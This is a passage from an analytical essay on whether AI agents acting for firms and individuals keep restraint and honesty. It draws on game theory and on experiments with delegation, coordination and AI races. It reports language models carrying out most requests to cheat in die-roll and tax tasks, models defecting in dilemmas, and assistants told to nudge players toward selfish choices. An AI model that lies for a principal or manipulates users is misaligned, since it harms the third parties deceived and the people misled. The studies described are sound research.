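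The new scenario also changes the decision. A real buyer knows she will be inside her own car, and her choice has almost no effect on the cars she meets on foot. In the invented city, she compares a risk of 12 with a risk of 0. The scenario that includes both sides ties her own car to the cars she meets on foot, so she compares a world of self-sacrificing cars, where her risk is 12, with a world of protective ones, where it is 60. This is more like voting on a universal rule than buying a car. The experiments may therefore show how to win support for a mandate, but not that anyone exempt from it would choose restraint.

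### How far cars resemble commercial agents

A self-sacrificing car and an honest sales agent both require their principal to give something up for other people's benefit, and someone sets how each will behave before the temptation arises. Carmakers are in much the same position as firms that build AI models. A carmaker that offers only self-sacrificing cars may lose customers to a rival whose cars protect their passengers first. A rule that binds both carmakers removes this risk, although both can still lose customers who decide not to buy a self-driving car.

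Assurance matters less to principals with cars than in bargaining. In the invented city, a self-sacrificing car adds 12 to its owner's risk whatever others drive. Other people's restraint makes her safer on foot but does not reduce that added risk. In the machine-parts firms' assurance game, by contrast, learning that the counterpart is honest changes which choice is better for a firm. People who refuse to buy a self-sacrificing car even when the law binds everyone else might therefore accept an honest bargaining agent when the law binds everyone else to use one.

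The car surveys are a better guide to cases in which agents harm third parties. A shop's customers, like pedestrians, can be harmed by a choice that someone else makes. But a shop whose agent deceives customers can also take business from its honest rival, while the owner of a car that puts its passengers first takes nothing from her neighbour. The surveys therefore cannot measure the competitive pressure on shops.

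The stakes also differ, and people's reluctance to risk their child's life is weak evidence of whether they would pay $10 more for a used bicycle to avoid lying to the seller. But most drivers will never face a crash dilemma, so the owner of a self-sacrificing car will probably never notice any loss. A sales agent may have a chance to profit from a lie every day, and a firm will see the profit it gives up through restraint in its accounts.

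Opting out also works differently for cars and sales agents. A person who rejects a regulated car can drive herself, and respondents in Study 5 were less willing to impose the sacrifice on human drivers than on computers. A shop that disliked a rule requiring honest agents could go back to human salespeople, but it would lose the agent's speed and low cost, and it would gain little if the law punished human lies too. If the rule covered only software, however, the shop could keep the agent for routine orders and use a person for the deals where lying was most tempting.

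## Do people stay as cooperative when an AI agent acts for them?

The conditional cooperators in the public goods games handled their own tokens. A firm that bargains through an AI agent picks a product, writes some instructions and may never see the lie its agent told to get a discount. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as a question for research. Early experiments, in which people set up simple programs to act for them, mostly found more cooperation, but later ones found that people cheated more through a machine when they did not have to spell out the cheating.

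### Deciding in advance

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, ran four experiments with bargaining tasks such as the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50% of the sum. Some participants played directly, while others set rules in advance for an agent that played for them. Those who programmed an agent were fairer.

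People may have been fairer mainly because they decided in advance, rather than because an agent acted for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were also fairer when they used the strategy method, as in the contribution tables, without being told about any agent. One explanation is that people who have to plan for every case want their rules to be consistent and fall back on social norms. Results from the contribution tables may therefore apply to programmed agents better than to decisions in the moment.

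The effect does not appear in every experiment. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch cite one in which deciding in advance made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, and another in which people who negotiated through a programmed agent demanded more than people who negotiated for themselves.

USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes a later study in which the same three researchers gave 1,225 volunteers a social dilemma involving autonomous vehicles. People cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles than when they drove themselves. The resulting paper, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, attributes this to the immediate selfish reward being less salient when people programmed their vehicles.

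However, the 2018 experiments found that people were less fair to someone represented by an agent. When both sides bargain through agents, planning ahead may make each principal fairer, but dealing with an agent may also make it easier to disregard the person it represents.

### Committing to a shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied delegation in a *collective-risk game*. Six players each start with 40 units of money and can give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group gives at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses the rest.

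This is an assurance game even for players who care only about money. If the other five give 20 each, a player who also gives 20 keeps 20 for certain, while a player who gives nothing has a one in ten chance of keeping 40, an average of 4. If the other five give nothing, the remaining player can't reach the target alone, so giving is pointless.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
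| Six humans | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six agents chosen from a menu of five | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents that participants configured | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three humans and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Participants who delegated could not change their agent once the game began. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think this commitment helped, because nobody could hold back halfway through out of temptation or disappointment. In the public goods games, players gave less each round as others let them down, whereas a program keeps to its rule and gives less only if the rule says to do so when others give little. But the samples are small. If two more human groups had reached the target, the success rate for human groups would have been 83%, almost the same as with agents.

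About 41% of participants configured their agents to give more when the others gave too little, 31% to give 2 every round, and only 10% to give more when the others did, as conditional cooperators would. In a game with a target, covering a shortfall protects a player's own money. The same rule also lets the player save money whenever the others give plenty, so Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard such rules as mostly selfish.

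A larger follow-up had mixed results. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people in groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if it missed the target. At that risk, a player who is sure the others will give their share earns 20 on average whether or not they give their own, so assurance alone gives a purely selfish player no reason to contribute. After one game, the groups played a second that they had not expected, and those using agents could reprogram them.

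People who delegated were still willing to contribute, and gave something in more rounds than people who played directly. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, delegating groups also gave more in total, but they did not reach the target significantly more often. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups playing directly reached the target in both games, and significantly fewer delegating groups did. Delegation made it harder to hit the target exactly because agents with fixed rules often gave too much or too little, while people playing directly could adjust as the total grew.

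In the mixed groups of the 2022 experiment, 80% of the 15 human players whose groups failed thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Such distrust may lead conditional cooperators to abandon restraint even when agents are doing their part.

### Asking for dishonesty without saying so

The programs in these games did exactly what their owners chose. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) varied how precisely people had to specify what a program should do. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three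 ways.

| Who reported, and how | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program given a rule for each number | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program given a goal on a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone writing a rule has to tell the machine to report a two as a six, while someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the method to it.

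The 15% may exaggerate the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who picked at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest. Even a small turn towards profit counted as dishonest, though it is milder than reporting a six every time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead.

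An interface could therefore change which game two firms are in. In the first machine-parts table, mutual restraint pays 3 and exploiting a restrained counterpart pays 5. Suppose an owner who orders a lie to an honest counterpart feels discomfort equivalent to losing 3. Exploitation is then worth 2, and the firms are in an assurance game. If the owner instead sets a goal of "maximum savings" and this reduces the discomfort to 1, exploitation is worth 4 and the prisoner's dilemma returns, although the owner's principles and the money at stake have not changed.

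The die-roll results also count against the view that people cheat only because they fear being exploited. No other participant could exploit the person reporting a roll, so nobody needed to cheat in self-defence. Assurance that other people's agents would be honest would have given those who cheated no new reason to be honest themselves. However, the money came from the researchers, and some participants may have felt freer to take it than to cheat a seller.

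People can also get dishonesty by choosing an agent that has been dishonest before. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose a human or machine agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. A builder that sells only restrained agents could lose such customers even if none of them would tell an agent to lie.

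### Agents that do as they are told

Most people who use AI agents now instruct them in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions for a die-roll task, for both human and machine agents, about a quarter said their instructions asked for some cheating. That is about the same share as when people gave explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to.

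Language models carried out requests for full cheating more often than human agents did. Köbis and colleagues passed the instructions to 975 human agents and to language models. They repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

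About 15 in every 100 principals asked for full cheating in the die-roll task. At these rates, human agents would carry out about four to six of those requests, and models would carry out about 14. Replacing people with compliant machines could more than double full cheating even if no principal became less honest. In the tax task, principals also intended machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, at an average of 83% compared with 85%.

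Warnings against dishonesty reduced compliance with requests to cheat, but general warnings had little effect on most models. GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any warning. In the die-roll task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually still cheated unless an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls came after the user's instructions. A user who wants to cheat will not add such a ban, so a builder or platform would have to add a different one for each task. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

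### Defaults in dilemmas and stag hunts

When instructions leave a decision to the agent, its own tendencies matter more. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In each, someone describes a high-stakes decision, such as a defence minister choosing whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played both sides. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff, which is mutual cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

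| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to playing each game according to its payoffs, usually defecting in the dilemmas and cooperating in the stag hunts. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in nearly every dilemma, so a selfish counterpart could have exploited it. Grok 4.1 Fast rarely cooperated in either game, so two firms that both wanted restraint could still fail to achieve it if they left the decision to agents like this.

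These tendencies also depend on how a principal describes the task. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less common on average in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A purchasing department that reduces a negotiation to a table of profits may therefore get a more selfish agent than a department that describes the supplier and how a bad deal would hurt it.

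Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. But messages and contracts backfired in chicken, where the best reply to restraint is to exploit it. Models often drove straight on once assured that the other side would swerve, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

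### Advice and control

An AI assistant can influence cooperation even when a person makes the final decision. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play five rounds of a collective-risk game, usually in groups of five. Players received 10 tokens each round and had to give an average of 6 to avoid an 80% chance of losing the rest. Some players first chose an amount, then chatted with an assistant for at least 30 seconds before making a final choice. The researchers told the assistant to encourage either higher or lower contributions. Some versions also tailored their arguments to how the player had divided money in an earlier test.

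| Assistant | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group met the target | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 of 5 | $0.68 |
| Cooperative | 6.62 | 4.29 of 5 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 of 5 | $0.71 |
| Selfish | 5.62 | 2.54 of 5 | $0.54 |
| Selfish, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 of 5 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants' effect faded after the first few rounds, while the selfish ones' lasted throughout the game. The selfish advice left players poorer because it undermined an arrangement that benefited everyone. If the other four give 6 tokens each, a player who also gives 6 keeps 4, while one who gives nothing keeps 10 only one time in five, or 2 on average.

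The comparison does not show that selfish advice is inherently more persuasive, because players without an assistant already gave slightly more than the target required, which left the cooperative assistants little room to improve the outcome. The selfish assistants also asked for bigger changes, typically a cut of two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones asked for one extra token.

People often did not want to hand over the whole decision. After the die-roll and tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help in a game in which groups of three traded coloured chips whose value differed between players. An *adviser* suggested a move, a *coach* commented on the player's own plan, and a *delegate* moved for the player, who could not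 veto its choice. The same language model powered all three. Each of the 243 participants played one game with each kind and could ignore the help on any turn. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none.

The groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain from trade, and access to a delegate added about 8 percentage points, though this increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The adviser and the coach made little difference. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it, and only 31% revised an offer after the coach's comments. A one-minute limit on proposals may have added to the delegate's advantage, because players waited about ten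 seconds for the model's advice and had less time to consider it.

Some of the benefit may have gone to players who did not delegate. In games with a delegate available, players who never used it to make an offer earned about 22% more than players in the earlier experiment, and slightly more than those who did use it. If delegation caused this pattern, each player would do best by leaving delegation to the others, and the group would lose much of the gain. But the 22% difference may be due to chance, and good bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves. Zhu and colleagues also found no such benefit in the adviser games, although the AI's accepted offers there created almost as much value.

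## Why can mutual restraint unravel even when everyone prefers it?

Both machine-parts firms in the assurance game prefer honesty, but they can still end up lying to each other because each must choose before it knows what the other has done.

### How sure a firm has to be

Suppose Firm A thinks there is a probability p that Firm B's agent is restrained. If A restrains its own agent, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise, an average of pR + (1 − p)S. If it leaves its agent unrestrained, it gets an average of pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S). R − T is what A loses by cheating an honest firm, and P − S is what it loses by trusting a dishonest one. The two sides are equal when

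p = (P − S) / (R − T + P − S),

which is the belief threshold.

With R at 6, T at 5, P at 1 and S at 0, the threshold is one half. If being exploited is worse, perhaps because a firm that overpays for parts then loses a customer of its own, and S is −1, the threshold rises to two thirds. A firm that sees a 60% chance that the other will restrain its agent now gets 3.2 on average by restraining its own and 3.4 by not doing so. It will let its agent lie even though it prefers honesty on both sides and thinks the other firm is probably honest. If the other firm can guess this, it has more reason to lie too.

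*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, distinguishes two ways one equilibrium can be better than another. A *payoff-dominant* equilibrium gives every player more. A *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. When two players have the same payoffs, restraint is risk-dominant if its belief threshold is below one half. In the machine-parts game, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant when S is 0. When S is −1, mutual lying is risk-dominant, even though mutual restraint is still payoff-dominant.

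If the firms differ, the test multiplies their losses from switching alone and compares the products. Suppose S is −1 for Firm A and 0 for Firm B, and B values mutual restraint at 8. Starting from mutual restraint, A would lose 1 by switching alone and B would lose 3, for a product of 3. Starting from mutual lying, A would lose 2 and B would lose 1, for a product of 2. Mutual restraint is now risk-dominant because its product is larger, although A still needs to be at least two-thirds sure that B will show restraint.

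Harsanyi and Selten originally held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant outcome when it differs from the risk-dominant one. Harsanyi abandoned that view in 1995 and adopted risk dominance instead.

### One defection among a hundred firms

With many firms, whether restraint holds depends on the distribution of their thresholds. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using as his main example a crowd in which each person joins a riot once enough others have.

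Suppose 100 firms all start out restrained, meaning that none of them lies. Firm 1 is a free rider and will lie whatever the others do. Firm 2 will lie once one other firm does, Firm 3 once two others do, and so on up to Firm 100, which holds out until the other 99 are all lying. Firm 1 therefore triggers Firm 2, the two of them trigger Firm 3, and eventually all 100 firms lie. If Firm 2 waited for two others instead of one, only Firm 1 would lie.

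| | Original list | Changed list |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 drops restraint after** | 0 others | 0 others |
| **Firm 2 drops restraint after** | 1 other | 2 others |
| **Firm 3 drops restraint after** | 2 others | 2 others |
| **Firms 4 to 100 drop restraint after** | 3 to 99 others | 3 to 99 others |
| **Unrestrained firms at the end** | 100 | 1 |

The change in Firm 2's preferences can be very small. Suppose Firm 2 deals equally often with each of the other 99 firms, and its T, P and S are 5, 1 and 0. If it values mutual restraint at 5.008, its belief threshold is 99.2%. Once Firm 1 lies, only 98.99% of Firm 2's counterparts are restrained, so it gives up restraint too. If it values mutual restraint at 5.012, its threshold is 98.8% and it stays restrained, so a difference of 0.004 in its payoff determines what the remaining 98 firms do.

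Granovetter argued that groups with almost identical preferences can behave in opposite ways. A visitor to both markets would find lying everywhere in one and almost nowhere in the other, and might wrongly conclude that one had attracted worse people.

The honest market is also still fragile. If Firm 50 lies by accident while Firm 1 is lying, Firms 2 and 3 will both stop being honest, and the rest will follow.

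Few real markets have such evenly spaced thresholds, but the spread of thresholds matters in less artificial cases too. In Group X, one of the two invented survey groups of 1,000 people, 80 were always restrained and 480 conditional cooperators could join them because all had a threshold of one half. Suppose instead that those 480 thresholds are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, so that the average is still one half. With 56% of the group restrained, everyone who needs more than that drops out, which leaves 392 people restrained. That is too few for many of them, so the number falls to about 190, and eventually all 480 conditional cooperators give up restraint. A survey that reported only the average threshold would not reveal this possibility. Demand for restrained agents can also fade gradually, without such a cascade.

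### The weakest link

The best-known experiment on coordination in groups comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). As Crawford (1991) describes it in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

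This is close to the strict version of Sen's assurance problem, in which a single holdout removes everyone else's reason to contribute. A player deciding between 7 and 1 expects to do better with 7 only if they believe there is more than a 50% chance that *all* the others will choose 7. With 15 others who decide independently, each must be more than 95% likely to choose 7, compared with more than 50% for a single partner.

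In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort of 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows what the groups were doing by the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one player chose 1 |
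|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Pairs did better partly because of their size, but also because the partners stayed the same. When players changed partners every round, Crawford notes, their efforts drifted without a clear trend. Fixed partners can teach each other what to expect, as can two firms with a long relationship.

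Van Huyck and his co-authors also ran a version in which earnings depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice did little harm. Groups of nine did not collapse, and nearly all of them settled within 5 or 10 rounds at the median they had started with, whether it was high or low. Bargaining is more like this version, so its main danger is a bad start. If firms expect lying when agents first enter a market, that expectation could sustain itself for a long time.

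Weber looked for a way to build large groups that cooperate. Five groups that started with 12 people all fell to an effort of 1. Weber started other groups with two people, let them settle, and added newcomers slowly, usually one at a time. When the newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds, five of nine groups kept the lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds after reaching 12 people, and three of those five kept it at 7. When newcomers had not seen those results, all three groups fell to 1 by the time they had eight members.

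Growth did not always work, since three of the nine informed groups were at 1 when they reached full size. But the results suggest that starting with a few firms that have a visible record of honest dealing could be a better way to build a restrained market than appealing to everyone at once.

### What predicts cooperation between two players

Two-player stag hunts allow a closer test of the belief threshold. In one experiment from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 90 points and mutual defection 60, while the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (T) and cooperating against a defector (S) varied. The table shows the share who cooperated in six of the games.

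| T | S | Belief threshold | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation was generally more common when the threshold was lower, and the differences grew as players gained experience. Risk dominance predicted cooperation less reliably than the threshold did. Cooperation was risk-dominant with T at 45 and S at 20, but only 40% of players cooperated by the last round. It was not risk-dominant with T at 85 and S at 40, yet 50% cooperated, perhaps because a player who cooperated alone lost only 20 points. Results also sometimes varied widely between sessions of the same game. With T at 25 and S at 10, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

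Dal Bó and colleagues also re-analysed eight earlier experiments with 970 people. Where defection was risk-dominant, cooperation by the eighth round ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others. One of these games, from a 1995 experiment by Straub, has the same payoffs, after rescaling, as the machine-parts game with S at −1. Nine of its ten players cooperated in the eighth round, although the threshold was two thirds. Ten people are too few to settle much, but the result is a reason not to assume that players will always make the risk-dominant choice.

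People also cooperated more when they played one game at a time than when they played 16. In one game with a threshold of about 0.62, cooperation rose with experience when it was the only game students played, but fell when it was one of 16. To test whether complexity was the cause, Dal Bó and colleagues gave players five options instead of two, which made little difference. A firm whose agents bargain in many markets at once may be more like the students who played 16 games.

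### Mistakes and recovery

Even when every firm in a market practises restraint, AI agents will occasionally lie, because instructions go wrong and models misbehave. In separate 1993 papers, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and H. Peyton Young, showed why such accidents favour the risk-dominant outcome over time. In their models, players usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing but sometimes make a random mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant outcome, because it takes fewer simultaneous mistakes to reach that outcome than to leave it.

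Suppose six machine-parts firms all deal with each other, S is −1, and each firm has a 5% chance of a mistake in any round. Each firm stays honest only if more than two thirds of its five counterparts are honest, so it can tolerate one liar but not two. About once every 30 rounds, at least two firms will lie by mistake in the same round. The others will then lie in the next round, and soon all six will. Restraint returns only if at least five firms are honest by mistake in the same round, which happens about once every 560,000 rounds.

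In a large market, independent mistakes almost never coincide in this way, since with 100 firms, about a third would have to err at the same time. But firms that use the same AI model may not make independent mistakes, because one faulty update could make all their agents lie at once. The result also depends on how firms learn. In some models where players copy whoever has done best instead of working out a best reply, they can settle on the payoff-dominant outcome.

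Temporarily changing the payoffs is one way back from a bad outcome. Van Huyck and his co-authors tried this by making effort free for their large groups. In the first round, 84% of players chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the cost returned, cooperation collapsed again, and within five rounds 84% of players were choosing 1. Even at 96%, the chance that 15 other people would all choose 7 was about 54%, barely above the threshold of one half.

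Jordi Brandts and David Cooper had more success in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), with groups of four whose pay also depended on the lowest effort in the group. After groups got stuck at low effort, a higher bonus for coordinating helped many of them recover. Large increases worked no better than small ones, and effort mostly stayed up when the bonus fell again. A temporary fine for lying would likewise have a lasting effect only if firms came to believe that nearly all the counterparts they depend on had changed.

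A committed minority can also change what others expect. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a person in a photograph. Participants played in changing pairs and earned money when they both chose the same name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name. Groups kept the old name when this minority was smaller than about a quarter of the group, but switched once it reached that size.

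In the naming game, one name was as good as another, and a player who used the wrong one only missed a small payment. An honest firm among liars loses money in every deal, so a committed minority has to be able to afford its losses until others join. The result therefore doesn't establish that 25% of firms can make a market honest. A determined minority of liars could also benefit from the same mechanism.

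### Racing because a rival races

In a longer contest, players can see a rival's last move and react to it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each run a company in a technology race. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

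The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half of that if the two tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. A company that lost the race faced no setback.

A single round of this race is a deadlock rather than an assurance game. Players who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while those who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earns 1.4 points more whatever the rival does. The payoffs rank T > P > R > S, as they did for the two online shops that both earned more by deceiving customers.

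The prize and the setback can change the game over a whole race. The table gives average total earnings for companies that make the same choice in every round, calculated with the formulas in Fernández Domingos and Han's paper.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 0.68 |
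| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 0.03 |

Someone choosing between these two fixed plans would need a lot of trust to be Safe when the maximum risk is 60%, and almost none when it is 90%. But real players can change course, which makes caution harder to sustain. Against a rival that is always Safe, a company that chooses Unsafe once and Safe afterwards wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, its risk of a setback is only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

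The 338 participants in the main analysis chose much the same way whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, compared with 64% when the maximum was 10%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

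The clearest other pattern was that players reacted to their rival. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. The round payoffs cannot explain this, since Unsafe earned the same extra 1.4 points in either case. Players may have been trying to keep up or retaliating.

The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern tended to reverse. The findings were also exploratory, and each choice depended on everything earlier in the race, so they do not show that falling behind caused the unsafe choices.

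The experiment shows how one side's unsafe choice can spread to the other. But every round rewarded mutual unsafe development more than mutual safety, so the experiment does not show people abandoning a restraint they both preferred. The setback also fell only on the company that took the risk, whereas in a real AI race much of the danger would fall on rivals and the public.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) repeated the race a month later with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic playing both sides. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the 56% for humans. The share ranged from 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

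The best predictor of an Unsafe choice also differed between models. It was the rival's last move for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the companies for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which matches the higher-earning choices in the table of whole-race earnings. If two firms use different models, each may therefore misjudge what will make the other's agent choose Unsafe. In races with three to five companies, which only two of the models ran, adding rivals had no consistent effect.

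Instructions had a larger effect than any of these factors. When Pham and colleagues told models to act for executives with different attitudes to risk, the models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often for the boldest executives than for the most cautious. Among human players, measured risk preferences had almost no relation to how they played. A principal who describes the company as bold could therefore start a race that the model would not have started on its own.

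It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. An agent with this weakness could recall the rules but be unable to tell whether its company was ahead.

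## What happens when restrained agents meet unrestrained ones?

A principal who doubts her counterparts can wait for them to show they can be trusted, or she can publicly restrain her own agent first. Ao and Wu use a model to work out who gains when some principals restrain their agents and others don't.

A share x of the population are conditional cooperators, and the rest care only about money. Nobody can tell the two types apart. Two principals meet at random, and each chooses an agent at no cost. A restrained agent can only cooperate, while an unrestrained one can cooperate or defect. Each principal then sees which kind of agent the other has chosen, and the two play a single prisoner's dilemma. Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the machine-parts firms' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With b set at 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to conditional cooperators.

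Without restrained agents, a conditional cooperator could expect cooperation with probability at most x, because selfish principals always defect. She defects when she thinks that probability is below one half, so when x is 0.4, everyone defects and earns 1.

Two conditional cooperators can trust each other if one visibly uses a restrained agent, because the other then gets 6 by cooperating and only 5 by defecting. The first conditional cooperator to adopt such an agent therefore gets 6 from every other conditional cooperator and 0 from every selfish principal. Her average is 6x, where x is the share of conditional cooperators. With an unrestrained agent, she would get 1. She does better by adopting if x is above one sixth, whereas cooperation without restrained agents requires x above one half.

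When x is 0.4, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt restrained agents. The others don't, because an unrestrained agent can return the cooperation of restrained agents and still protect its principal from selfish ones. If all but one of the conditional cooperators adopted, the remaining one would average 3 with an unrestrained agent and 2.4 with a restrained one. At 70% adoption, the two choices are equally good.

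| Principal and agent | Share of population | Average payoff, counting b | Average money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, restrained | 28% | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator, unrestrained | 12% | 2.40 | 1.56 |
| Selfish, unrestrained | 60% | 2.12 | 2.12 |

Everyone is better off than when they all earned 1, but selfish principals make the most money. They get 5 from each restrained agent they meet and 1 from everyone else. A selfish principal who adopted a restrained agent would average only 1.20.

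### How restraint loses its users

Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type makes more money becomes more common, as might happen if more profitable firms grew faster. The table shows the results of their formulas as the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40%.

| Conditional cooperators | Share of them who adopt | Restrained agents in the population | Their average money | Selfish principals' average money |
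|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
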